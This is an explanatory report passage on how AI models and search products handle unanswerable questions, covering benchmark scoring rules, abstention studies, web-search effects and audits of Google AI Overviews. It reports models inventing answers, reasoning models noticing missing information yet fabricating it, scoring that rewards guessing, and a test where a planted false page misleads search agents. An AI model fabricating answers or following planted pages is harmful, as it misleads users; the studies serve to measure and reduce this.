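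A single accuracy figure can hide a large imbalance in a real model too. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 340 answerable problems in mathematics, history and science and 404 that lacked necessary information. The model was 68.0% accurate overall, but 92.1% accurate on the answerable problems and 47.8% on the others. Li and Gu then trained it on one unanswerable problem, about a phone call whose initial rate was missing. Its accuracy rose to 85.9% on unanswerable problems and fell to 89.1% on answerable ones.

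Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many queries are unanswerable. The training raised accuracy by 38.1 points on unanswerable problems and lowered it by 3.0 points on answerable ones, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 7% of problems are unanswerable. These were reasoning problems rather than searches, but the same calculation applies to any system whose accuracy is measured separately on answerable and unanswerable questions.

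### Why accuracy can reward guessing

Many tests contain only answerable questions and give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including a null answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores, which favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests help to explain why language models still make things up.

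In one study, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the same study, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with invented details.

The ten tests mostly cover exams, mathematics, reasoning and programming, and none covers web question answering. The researchers argue that search doesn't remove the problem, because a guess is still worth more than a null answer whenever the search fails to settle the question.

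The argument depends on null answers never scoring. In SQuAD 2.0 and the System A example, a correct null scores as much as a correct answer. If a system estimates a 30% chance that its best answer is right and a 50% chance that the query is unanswerable, answering scores 0.3 points on average and a null scores 0.5. The system should therefore abstain, even though wrong answers carry no penalty. Adding unanswerable queries to a test thus removes part of the incentive to guess. The incentive remains when the system estimates almost no chance that the query is unanswerable, even if its best answer is probably wrong.

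It is harder to show that benchmark scores have shaped how models behave. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, tested part of it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This simple method reduced wrong answers but also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, but the experiment doesn't measure how often developers make decisions that way.

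The same paper gives an example from OpenAI's own models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

### Penalties and the break-even rule

One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark by Xiao Yang and colleagues for systems that retrieve web pages, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing (null) answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

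The size of the penalty determines how confident a system should be before it answers. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right and *c* the penalty for a wrong one, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a null. On average, answering earns

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than zero when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), so the system should answer only above that level of confidence.

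| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues first choose a confidence threshold *t*, then set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same rule rearranged. Their 2025 preprint pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 paper. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

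Another proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, which is called an open rubric. For example, a prompt might say that a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. A system can then guess freely when the penalty is small and abstain more often when it is large. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that guesses the right amount for one penalty will guess too much or too little for another. With open rubrics, GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini on accuracy, because it guessed more when instructed to.

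Choosing the penalty is the harder problem. The 2026 paper contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym, which may do little harm, with a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm to the user, but that harm varies by question and person. The researchers therefore settle for penalties that are explicit, even if somewhat arbitrary.

Whether System A or System B ranks higher depends on the penalty for a bad answer. If each bad answer loses *c* points and each null scores zero, A scores 480 − 180*c* and B scores 360 − 50*c*. The scores are equal when *c* is 120/130, or about 0.92. With no penalty, A leads by 480 to 360. B leads by 310 to 300 with a penalty of 1, and by 210 to −60 with a penalty of 3.

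This calculation scores both a correct null and a missed answer as zero. If a correct null also earns a point, the totals become 760 − 180*c* for A and 730 − 50*c* for B, and B scores higher once the penalty *c* exceeds 0.23. The score given to a null answer can therefore matter as much as the penalty for a wrong one.

Some measures discourage guessing without an explicit penalty. Anselmo Peñas and Álvaro Rodrigo proposed c@1 in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (2011). It gives each unanswered question partial credit equal to the system's accuracy on the whole test:

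c@1 = (correct + unanswered × correct/total) / total.

On the 600 answerable queries, System A has 480 correct answers and 60 nulls. Each null earns 0.8 points, for a c@1 score of 0.88. System B's 220 nulls earn 0.6 each, for a score of 0.82. The break-even point for answering depends on the system's own results, so a system with few correct answers has more reason to guess than one with many. Replacing one more null with an answer raises A's expected score if its confidence is above about 73%, and B's if its confidence is above about 44%.

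SimpleQA has an F-score, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. On the answerable queries, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.73. Attempting one more question raises the expected F-score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. This threshold is 42% for A and at most 50% for any system. The F-score therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

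| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour on all queries | **76%** | 73% |
| Average of the two separate accuracies | 75% | **76%** |
| c@1, answerable queries only | **0.88** | 0.82 |
| F-score, answerable queries only | **0.84** | 0.73 |
| Correct answers minus bad ones, all queries | 300 | **310** |
| Bad answers among those shown | 27% | **12%** |

System B could simply be System A with a stricter confidence threshold, so researchers also draw risk–coverage curves, which show the trade-off at every threshold.

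### A current example: AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divide by the number of questions and multiply by 100. Partially correct answers and null answers score zero. Before each question, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The prompt, as described, gives no numerical threshold, but the scoring implies a confidence threshold of 50%.

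When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring but note that it hardly arises in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

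Scores have risen a lot since then. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1, released in October, leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the figures show.

The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly (79 − 67). The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which divides incorrect answers by all the responses that weren't fully correct:

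incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Fable 5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, and 12 divided by 21 is 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), leaves partially correct answers out of its short definition, but the paper and the current results page include them.

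A rate of 57% means that, of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 57% and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. It doesn't mean that more than half of all the model's answers are invented. The rate can be much lower when the same wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
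|---|---|---|
| all questions | 31% | 12% |
| questions without a fully correct answer (the "hallucination rate") | 48% | about 57% |
| answers given (selective risk) | about 46% | about 13% |

The bottom row ignores partially correct answers, and counting them would lower both figures slightly. The two columns also use different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the newer model gives far fewer wrong answers, while its "hallucination rate" appears to have gone up. This is because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left in the denominator, and it still gives wrong answers to about half of those.

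The models with the lowest hallucination rates in December were Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny for a current language model and leaves little room to store facts. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 8% of the other 95%, or 7.6% of all questions, and about 60% of its answers would be wrong. A low hallucination rate shows that a model usually gives no answer when it doesn't know, but users may still have little reason to trust the answers it does give.

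Gemini 4 Carbon is a more serious rival to Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. Its accuracy must be lower than Fable's, or it would lead on net score. If its accuracy were 60%, for example, it would give wrong answers to about 1.6% of the questions and would overtake Fable once the penalty exceeded about 1.8. A user who wants answers only when the model's confidence is at least two-thirds might then prefer Carbon, even though Fable is first in the published ranking.

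AA-Omniscience covers only part of what a web question-answering system does. The models have no search tool or other source material. Every question has an answer, so UD and UN can't occur. A search system might find an answer that its model couldn't give alone, or take a wrong answer from a misleading page when the model alone would have been right.

Tests that do include search don't always allow null answers. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench, which has 211 multi-step search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with details missing or wrong. In the main version, an agent can ask a simulated user for clarification. In a version without that option, the prompt rules out "I cannot answer" and "not found" as results and instructs the agent to keep searching until it finds the answer. Every task has an answer, so this is a reasonable way to measure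 how well an agent can find one, but it can't show whether the agent knows when to stop.

The main version also gives some credit for guessing. On the ambiguous steps that nine models all reached, agents that answered after at most three searches without asking the user were right 56.5% of the time on average, and these correct answers counted as passes. Agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of them. Tao and colleagues record separately whether the agent noticed the ambiguity, so a lucky guess raises the agent's pass rate but still counts as a failure to ask.

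## What does access to web search do to each kind of output?

Web search can help a model find answers, but it can also bring up a page that seems to answer an unanswerable question. The model then gives a wrong answer instead of a correct null answer.

### The same models with and without search

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,188 queries, with and without a search tool. Half of the queries are unanswerable ones from existing datasets. The researchers matched these with answerable queries of similar length and meaning, so that a model couldn't tell the two groups apart by style.

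| Category | Unanswerable example | Answerable example | Unanswerable queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | "Where was the last world cup held?" | 146 |
| False premise | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" | 192 |
| Underspecified | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" | 256 |

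They also removed questions that a search might make answerable. One asked when a television character died, and it had been labeled while the character was still alive.

In the main experiment, the search tool covered a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025, not the open web. Each search returned three passages of about 100 words. A model could search up to ten times, or not at all.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether replies were abstentions, using a definition adapted from *AbstentionBench*. It agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable queries. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labeled the reply an abstention and the annotator didn't, so the published abstention rates are probably a little too high. The check used only one annotator and replies from only one model, GPT-4o-mini itself.

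| Model | Correct on answerable queries, no search | With search | Abstained on unanswerable queries, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7% | 72.1% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
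| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 71.3% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| Published mean | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

Xie and colleagues summarise this as a 24.0% improvement in answer accuracy and a 12.8% decline in abstention. Those are relative changes. In percentage points, answer accuracy rose by 13.3 and abstention fell by 7.0.

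Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The 60.8% figure seems to use a different average from the rest of the column, and would be 65.4% if calculated like the others. Without Hermes, mean abstention falls by about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, while answer accuracy still rises by 12.6 points. Abstention fell for seven of the other eight models and rose slightly for Kimi-K2. Each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so most of these changes mean little individually.

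The effect also depends on why the query is unanswerable. With Hermes again excluded, the models abstained on about 63% of queries with unknown answers, with or without search. Search lowered abstention from 68% to 64% on queries with false premises and from 27% to 23% on underspecified queries. Even without search, the models directly answered nearly three quarters of the underspecified queries.

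### From Wikipedia to the open web

Six of the models, not including Hermes, also searched three other sources: a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia removed, and the open web. The costs below count the tokens (roughly, word pieces) that a model writes, plus an amount for the text it reads and 500 tokens for each search. The cost per correct response is this total divided by the combined number of correct answers and correct abstentions.

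| Source | Correct on answerable queries | Abstained on unanswerable queries | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8% | 52.4% | 324 |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web pages | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Open web | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

All six models abstained less with open web search than without it, by 4.2 to 7.9 points. This is better evidence for a harmful effect than the published mean for Wikipedia, because it doesn't depend on a single model. But part of the drop may come from the grading. The judge's instructions include a passage about search, under which a reply that expresses doubt but keeps trying to answer is not an abstention. The judge may have counted replies as abstentions more readily when they were written without a search tool.

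The noisy pages had a surprisingly small effect on abstention. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model may more easily detect that it has no answer when all the results are poor. However, it searches repeatedly, which costs more than three times as much as using current Wikipedia.

On these averages, web search seems to do more good than harm for a search product. Suppose 200 of 1,000 queries are unanswerable, in line with Wang's estimate from Bing's logs. Access to the open web would raise the number of correct answers from about 478 to 578, but it would also raise the number of answers to unanswerable queries from about 95 to 107. If each error counts the same, search lowers overall accuracy only when more than about two thirds of queries are unanswerable. However, real unanswerable queries will differ from the ones in this test, and many may be underspecified, the category in which models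 abstain least.

### The five outcomes

The published rates give four shares of all outputs instead of five. The shares below are for o4-mini, with the three categories weighted equally and Wikipedia as the source.

| Outcome | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (AD+) | 31% | 37% |
| Wrong or missed answer (AD− or AN) | 19% | 13% |
| Correct null (UN) | 26% | 25% |
| Answer to an unanswerable query (UD) | 24% | 25% |

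Weighting the categories by size changes the right-hand column slightly, to 38%, 12%, 23% and 27%. Half of the queries in the test had no answer, and with or without weighting, about a quarter of o4-mini's outputs with search were answers to these unanswerable queries.

The second row doesn't show whether search mainly replaced wrong answers or nulls with correct answers. If it mainly replaced wrong answers, users saw fewer bad answers in total, even with the small rise in UD, but if it mainly replaced nulls, they may have seen more. The judge graded replies to answerable queries as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the researchers could have separated AD− from AN, but the paper reports only the share that was correct.

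Full counts of each kind of output are rare. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) provides them for systems that answer business questions from a database instead of the web. Half of the 80 test tasks are answerable. The others are ambiguous, need something that isn't in the database or involve a prohibited action. Fixed rules determine when Lee's agent answers, while the baseline is a larger model with a direct prompt and none of those rules.

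| Outcome | Lee's agent | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (AD+) | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong answer (AD−) | 0 | 4 |
| Missed answer (AN) | 16 | 4 |
| Answer to an unanswerable query (UD) | 13 | 29 |
| Correct null (UN) | 27 | 11 |
| Database query failed | 0 | 16 |

The agent gave no wrong answers on the answerable tasks and missed 16, which alone would make it look extremely cautious, but it also gave 13 bad answers, all of them UD. The test is small, and Lee discloses that the agent's word list had contained phrases that could only have come from the test questions. Lee removed them before the final run, but some design choices may still reflect knowledge of the questions.

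### Why a search can produce an answer where none exists

One of the unanswerable queries was "List two dragons that cotton rat can eat." Without search, GPT-4o-mini replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two real lizards, the Australian water dragon and the Chinese water dragon, and said they might eat a cotton rat. The search had found true information about something similar, and the model changed the question to fit it.

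Kimi-K2 did much the same when asked for the coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, it answered that the city has no accepted location, but with search it gave the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some enthusiasts have linked to the legend.

Pages like these are easy to find, but few pages indicate that a question is flawed or has no answer, since hardly anyone writes a page to explain that tigers don't lay eggs. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the passages that five models retrieved for unanswerable queries, only 13–22% of the passages indicated that the question was flawed or had no answer.

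The researchers then grouped the unanswerable queries by how many of the retrieved passages gave such a warning.

| Retrieved passages with a warning | Abstention rate, range across six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16–20% | 17% |
| Some, up to half | 36–57% | 50% |
| More than half | 72–84% | 76% |
| All | 89–99% | 92% |

According to the paper's caption, a second set of figures gives the percentage of queries in each group. Those figures are close to 0, 33, 67 and 100 for every model, so they can't be shares of one total. They appear to be the share of passages with a warning, so the size of each group is unknown.

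The pattern is strong, but it doesn't prove that the warnings cause the abstentions. Atlantis, for example, is so famous as a legend that a model might abstain whether or not it retrieves a warning. The group without warnings may also include many irrelevant passages, since the classifier's only two labels were "warning" and "no warning". When the researchers added ten artificial warning passages per query to the collection, mean abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search tool rarely ranked those passages highly.

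The five models also retrieved 1.8 to 2.5 times as many passages for the unanswerable queries as for the answerable ones, though there were equal numbers of each. This fits the researchers' suggestion that models treat an unknowable answer as a sign that they haven't searched enough.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) points out that for a search agent, whether a question is answerable changes as evidence accumulates. After one failed search, the agent can't tell whether the answer doesn't exist or the search terms were bad. The search tool doesn't help, because it normally returns its closest matches even if none could answer the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) proposes a tool that can return an explicit null in that case.

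### Text that doesn't contain the answer

Joren and colleagues studied a related problem, where the question has an answer but the retrieved text may not be sufficient to give it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Two smaller models, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often gave wrong answers or abstained even with sufficient text, so better retrieval would fix only some of the errors.

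On Musique, the dataset of multi-step questions, retrieval increased the share of correct answers. But when the models did not answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

Insufficient text can still be useful. Models given insufficient context sometimes correctly answered questions they got wrong with no retrieved text, so an incomplete page had apparently supplied the missing information. A rule that blocks every answer without full support would therefore remove correct answers along with wrong ones.

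### More searching and more reasoning

Most of the evidence suggests that systems that search several times and reason for longer are not better at recognising unanswerable queries.

Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches that o4-mini could make with its own search tool. The average of its two accuracies rose from 57.4% without search to 59.9% with one search and 60.9% with up to three, then stayed flat or fell slightly, ending at 60.1% with a limit of 19. Between no search and the limit of 19, abstention on unanswerable queries fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, and the number of tokens used per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120.

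Increasing reasoning effort changed the results much less. Moving o4-mini from low to high effort lowered abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven queries, and raised answer accuracy by half a point. The researchers describe this as a tradeoff between the two accuracies, but changes this small could easily be chance. The cost per correct response nearly tripled, which is a clearer result.

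*AbstentionBench* found a larger effect from training models to reason. It tested 20 models, without search, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One was how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Larger size didn't help much, since Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average abstention rate.

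The reasoning models sometimes wrote in their working that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs of recognising that a problem couldn't be solved, yet didn't abstain. A model can therefore detect that a question is unanswerable and still produce a UD.

Training may be part of the reason. *AbstentionBench* compared successive versions of one model family, Tülu 3, and found that abstention got worse at the training stage that rewards answers a program can check. That stage resembles a test that gives no credit for null answers. The evidence comes from only one model family.

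A chatbot may be more likely to answer a question it shouldn't if it has just answered several ordinary ones. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same final query after up to eight others. When the earlier queries were all answerable, the model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final query. When they were all unanswerable, it abstained as often or slightly more often.

### One misleading page

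A search can also lead a system to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have been right. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks that require an agent to combine several records. In one, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of documents lead to the correct supplier, Brindle Components, but no single document names it as the answer. The agent does each task twice. In the second run of this one, the collection also contains a short trade review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication as the supplier.

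| Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The last column covers only the tasks that the model had solved without the false page. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved too few tasks without the false page for a useful comparison. Because every task is answerable, the errors are wrong answers (AD−), and most repeat exactly the false information on the page.

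In all 100 tasks, GPT-5.4 retrieved both the false page and at least one of the true records. But it stopped sooner, after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of supporting records in only 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers skipped the search and gave it all the records along with the false page, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. The agent could resolve the conflict when it had all the records, but when it had to search for them, it usually accepted the false page's answer.

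The false claim replaced 54% of GPT-5.4's correct answers even when it appeared as an anonymous forum post, compared with 84% when it appeared as the trade review. An official-looking audit report replaced no more correct answers than the review did.

These results are close to a worst case for ordinary searches, because the researchers wrote the false pages to match the questions and made sure that no true page stated the answer directly. Many pages do state the answer to a common question, such as who invented the telegraph. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a page that stated the correct answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12% to 63%. The danger is greatest for obscure questions that few pages besides the bad one address, as with the satirical article about eating rocks.

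### What newer agents do with vague requests

Wen and colleagues tested three deep research agents, including GPT-5.4, which is much newer than the models in the over-searching experiment. When the researchers removed nearly all the important details from a request, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of cases, depending on the benchmark. In 55–74% it gave no indication that anything was missing. The other two agents, both smaller, almost never asked for clarification.

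GPT-5.4 responded with a clarifying question mainly when very little of the request was left. When the researchers removed only the scope, such as the place, period or group of people, it did so in fewer than 2% of cases. Those requests may be riskier in practice because they still look complete. One original question was about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, one of the smaller agents wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell by half.

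When a request was missing details, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the request, and more came from neither the request nor any page the agents had read. The agents were apparently filling the gaps with assumptions from their training. They also retrieved more new pages, although searching more widely can't recover a detail that only the user knows, and they made no greater use of those pages in later searches.

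### How current is this evidence?

Newer models have replaced all nine in the over-searching experiment, as well as those that *AbstentionBench* and Joren and colleagues tested. The newest models in any of these search tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are older than the Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 models at the top of AA-Omniscience. The effects of search may now be much larger or smaller, particularly since current models differ so widely in how often they abstain without it.

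*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how quickly search agents improved. The benchmark has 900 difficult research tasks, many of which ask for a complete list. The deep research version of o4-mini, which Xie and colleagues also tested, got 40% of the tasks fully correct and 24% entirely incorrect. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent got 66% fully correct and 10% entirely incorrect.

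But every task in the benchmark has an answer, so we can't tell from these figures whether the better agents are also better at recognising when there isn't one. A claim that no answer exists counts as fully incorrect on the single-answer tasks. On a task about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold the data, reported that it couldn't open the file and stopped. Gemini Deep Research kept looking elsewhere and got part of the list right.

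## How often do deployed search products answer, err or stay silent?

Xie and colleagues chose the models, the queries and the searchable pages for the over-searching experiment. Outsiders who test a live search product can only enter queries and record what comes back. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, considers this the only option because the products rarely give researchers more controlled access. The results depend heavily on which queries the testers choose and how they treat queries that get no answer.

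### How often does an AI Overview appear?

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used software to search Google for the queries trending in the United States each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, in a browser with no search history. An AI Overview appeared in 7,583 of 55,393 searches, or 13.7%.

| Queries | Number | With an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
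| Not phrased as questions | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Phrased as questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Beginning with "how" | 535 | 84.3% |
| Beginning with "who" | 353 | 47.9% |
| Beginning with "did" | 211 | 39.8% |
| Two words long | 22,941 | 3.4% |
| Six or more words long | 3,608 | 58.1% |

Only 7.6% of the searches counted as questions, meaning that they began with one of 15 words, such as "who", "how" or "is". More than half of the sample was about sports, and someone who types the names of two teams probably wants the score or a link to the match. The 64.7% figure for questions is therefore more useful for assessing question answering, though it leaves out questions typed as fragments, like "cost to mail letter to usa".

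Xu and colleagues counted only Overviews, so Google may have answered some of the other 35.3% of questions with a featured snippet. They also didn't judge which questions had an answer, so we can't tell from their data how many of the missing Overviews were missed answers (AN) and how many were correct nulls (UN).

When a query trended again on a later day, Google made the same decision about whether to show an Overview 95.9% of the time. But when both searches produced an Overview, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and most of the cited pages were different. Two wordings can give the same answer, but Common Sense Media's *Google Search* also describes Google's AI features answering the same question differently from one search to the next. A single search is therefore better evidence of whether Google shows an Overview for a query than of what answer the Overview gives.

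In seven searches, the results page's code contained the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search", hidden from the user. Someone complained on Mozilla's forum about a similar notice that appeared only in Firefox, which may have displayed the hidden text by mistake.

### Google's reasons for withholding an Overview

Google's 2025 document lists several reasons, which correspond to different kinds of null answer. It doesn't give thresholds or a full list of topics.

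| Reason for showing no Overview | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| It would add nothing to the ordinary results | AN, though a link or snippet may supply the answer |
| Low confidence in the quality of the response | AN or UN |
| The topic is highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous | AN or UN, since the rule concerns the topic |
| Accuracy depends on up-to-the-minute information | AN or UN |
| The web has little good material on the query (a "data void") | mostly UN |

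Only the last reason is mainly about whether an answer exists, so a missing Overview is weak evidence that a query is unanswerable. Google also says it aims to show links and existing search features in AI Mode when a query suggests that the user is in a vulnerable situation, such as one involving self-harm.

Google shows Overviews on some sensitive subjects. For "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where bad information could do serious damage, Google says it sets a higher bar for sources and, in many cases, reminds users to consult an expert. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that Overviews appeared for 26.6% of health searches, nearly twice the average. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government.

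Xu and colleagues read the low rate for politics as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices. That may be right, but they didn't adjust the comparison between topics for how people phrased their queries. If trending political queries are mostly the names of politicians, few would produce an Overview even without a special rule for politics.

The rule about fast-moving topics is hard to see in the data. Google showed Overviews for 32.1% of trending queries on 2 April, when the Artemis II mission launched, more than double the usual rate. The rate was 22.3% on 16 March, when the Oscars were in the news. Both events were scheduled and widely covered in advance, so they are an imperfect test of how often Overviews appear when a story breaks unexpectedly.

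### Do the cited pages support the Overviews?

Xu and colleagues also had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Support in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
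| Conflicting information | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gave 2023) |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
| Nothing on the point | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

Of the claims, 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and the retrieved text didn't address another 7.0%. About 42% of the Overviews had no unsupported claims. Two people checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 98.

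The study probably counts some supported claims as unsupported, because its software didn't read social media or video pages, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That figure is too low by the study's own definitions, because a claim that one page supports and another contradicts still counts as a conflict. If only the unaddressed claims in those Overviews were reclassified as supported, the share would fall to about 6.7%.

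Only 48% of the claims in the "Climate" category had support, mostly because weather pages change by the hour and had new figures by the time the software read them. The category had just 128 Overviews, so it had little effect on the total.

All these figures measure whether pages support what an Overview says. A supported claim can still be false, because an Overview can faithfully repeat a page's mistake. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google responded to the study by saying that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and can go beyond what the user asked.

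### The Oumi audit

To measure accuracy, auditors need questions with known answers. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions for The New York Times, whose article the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran the questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex ones, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. It used GPT-5 to check whether each Overview contained the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited text supported each sentence.

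| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct Overviews without full support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The 54% follows from the two figures above it. Overviews became more accurate, but a user who clicked the links was less likely to find all of the overview's information there.

Oumi found support for only 67% of individual claims in the later round, compared with 89% in the study by Xu and colleagues. Much of this gap could arise because Oumi checked claims against the passages that Google's citation links highlight, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of each page. Oumi acknowledges that it can't know which text Gemini received. Oumi's questions were also more obscure than trending searches.

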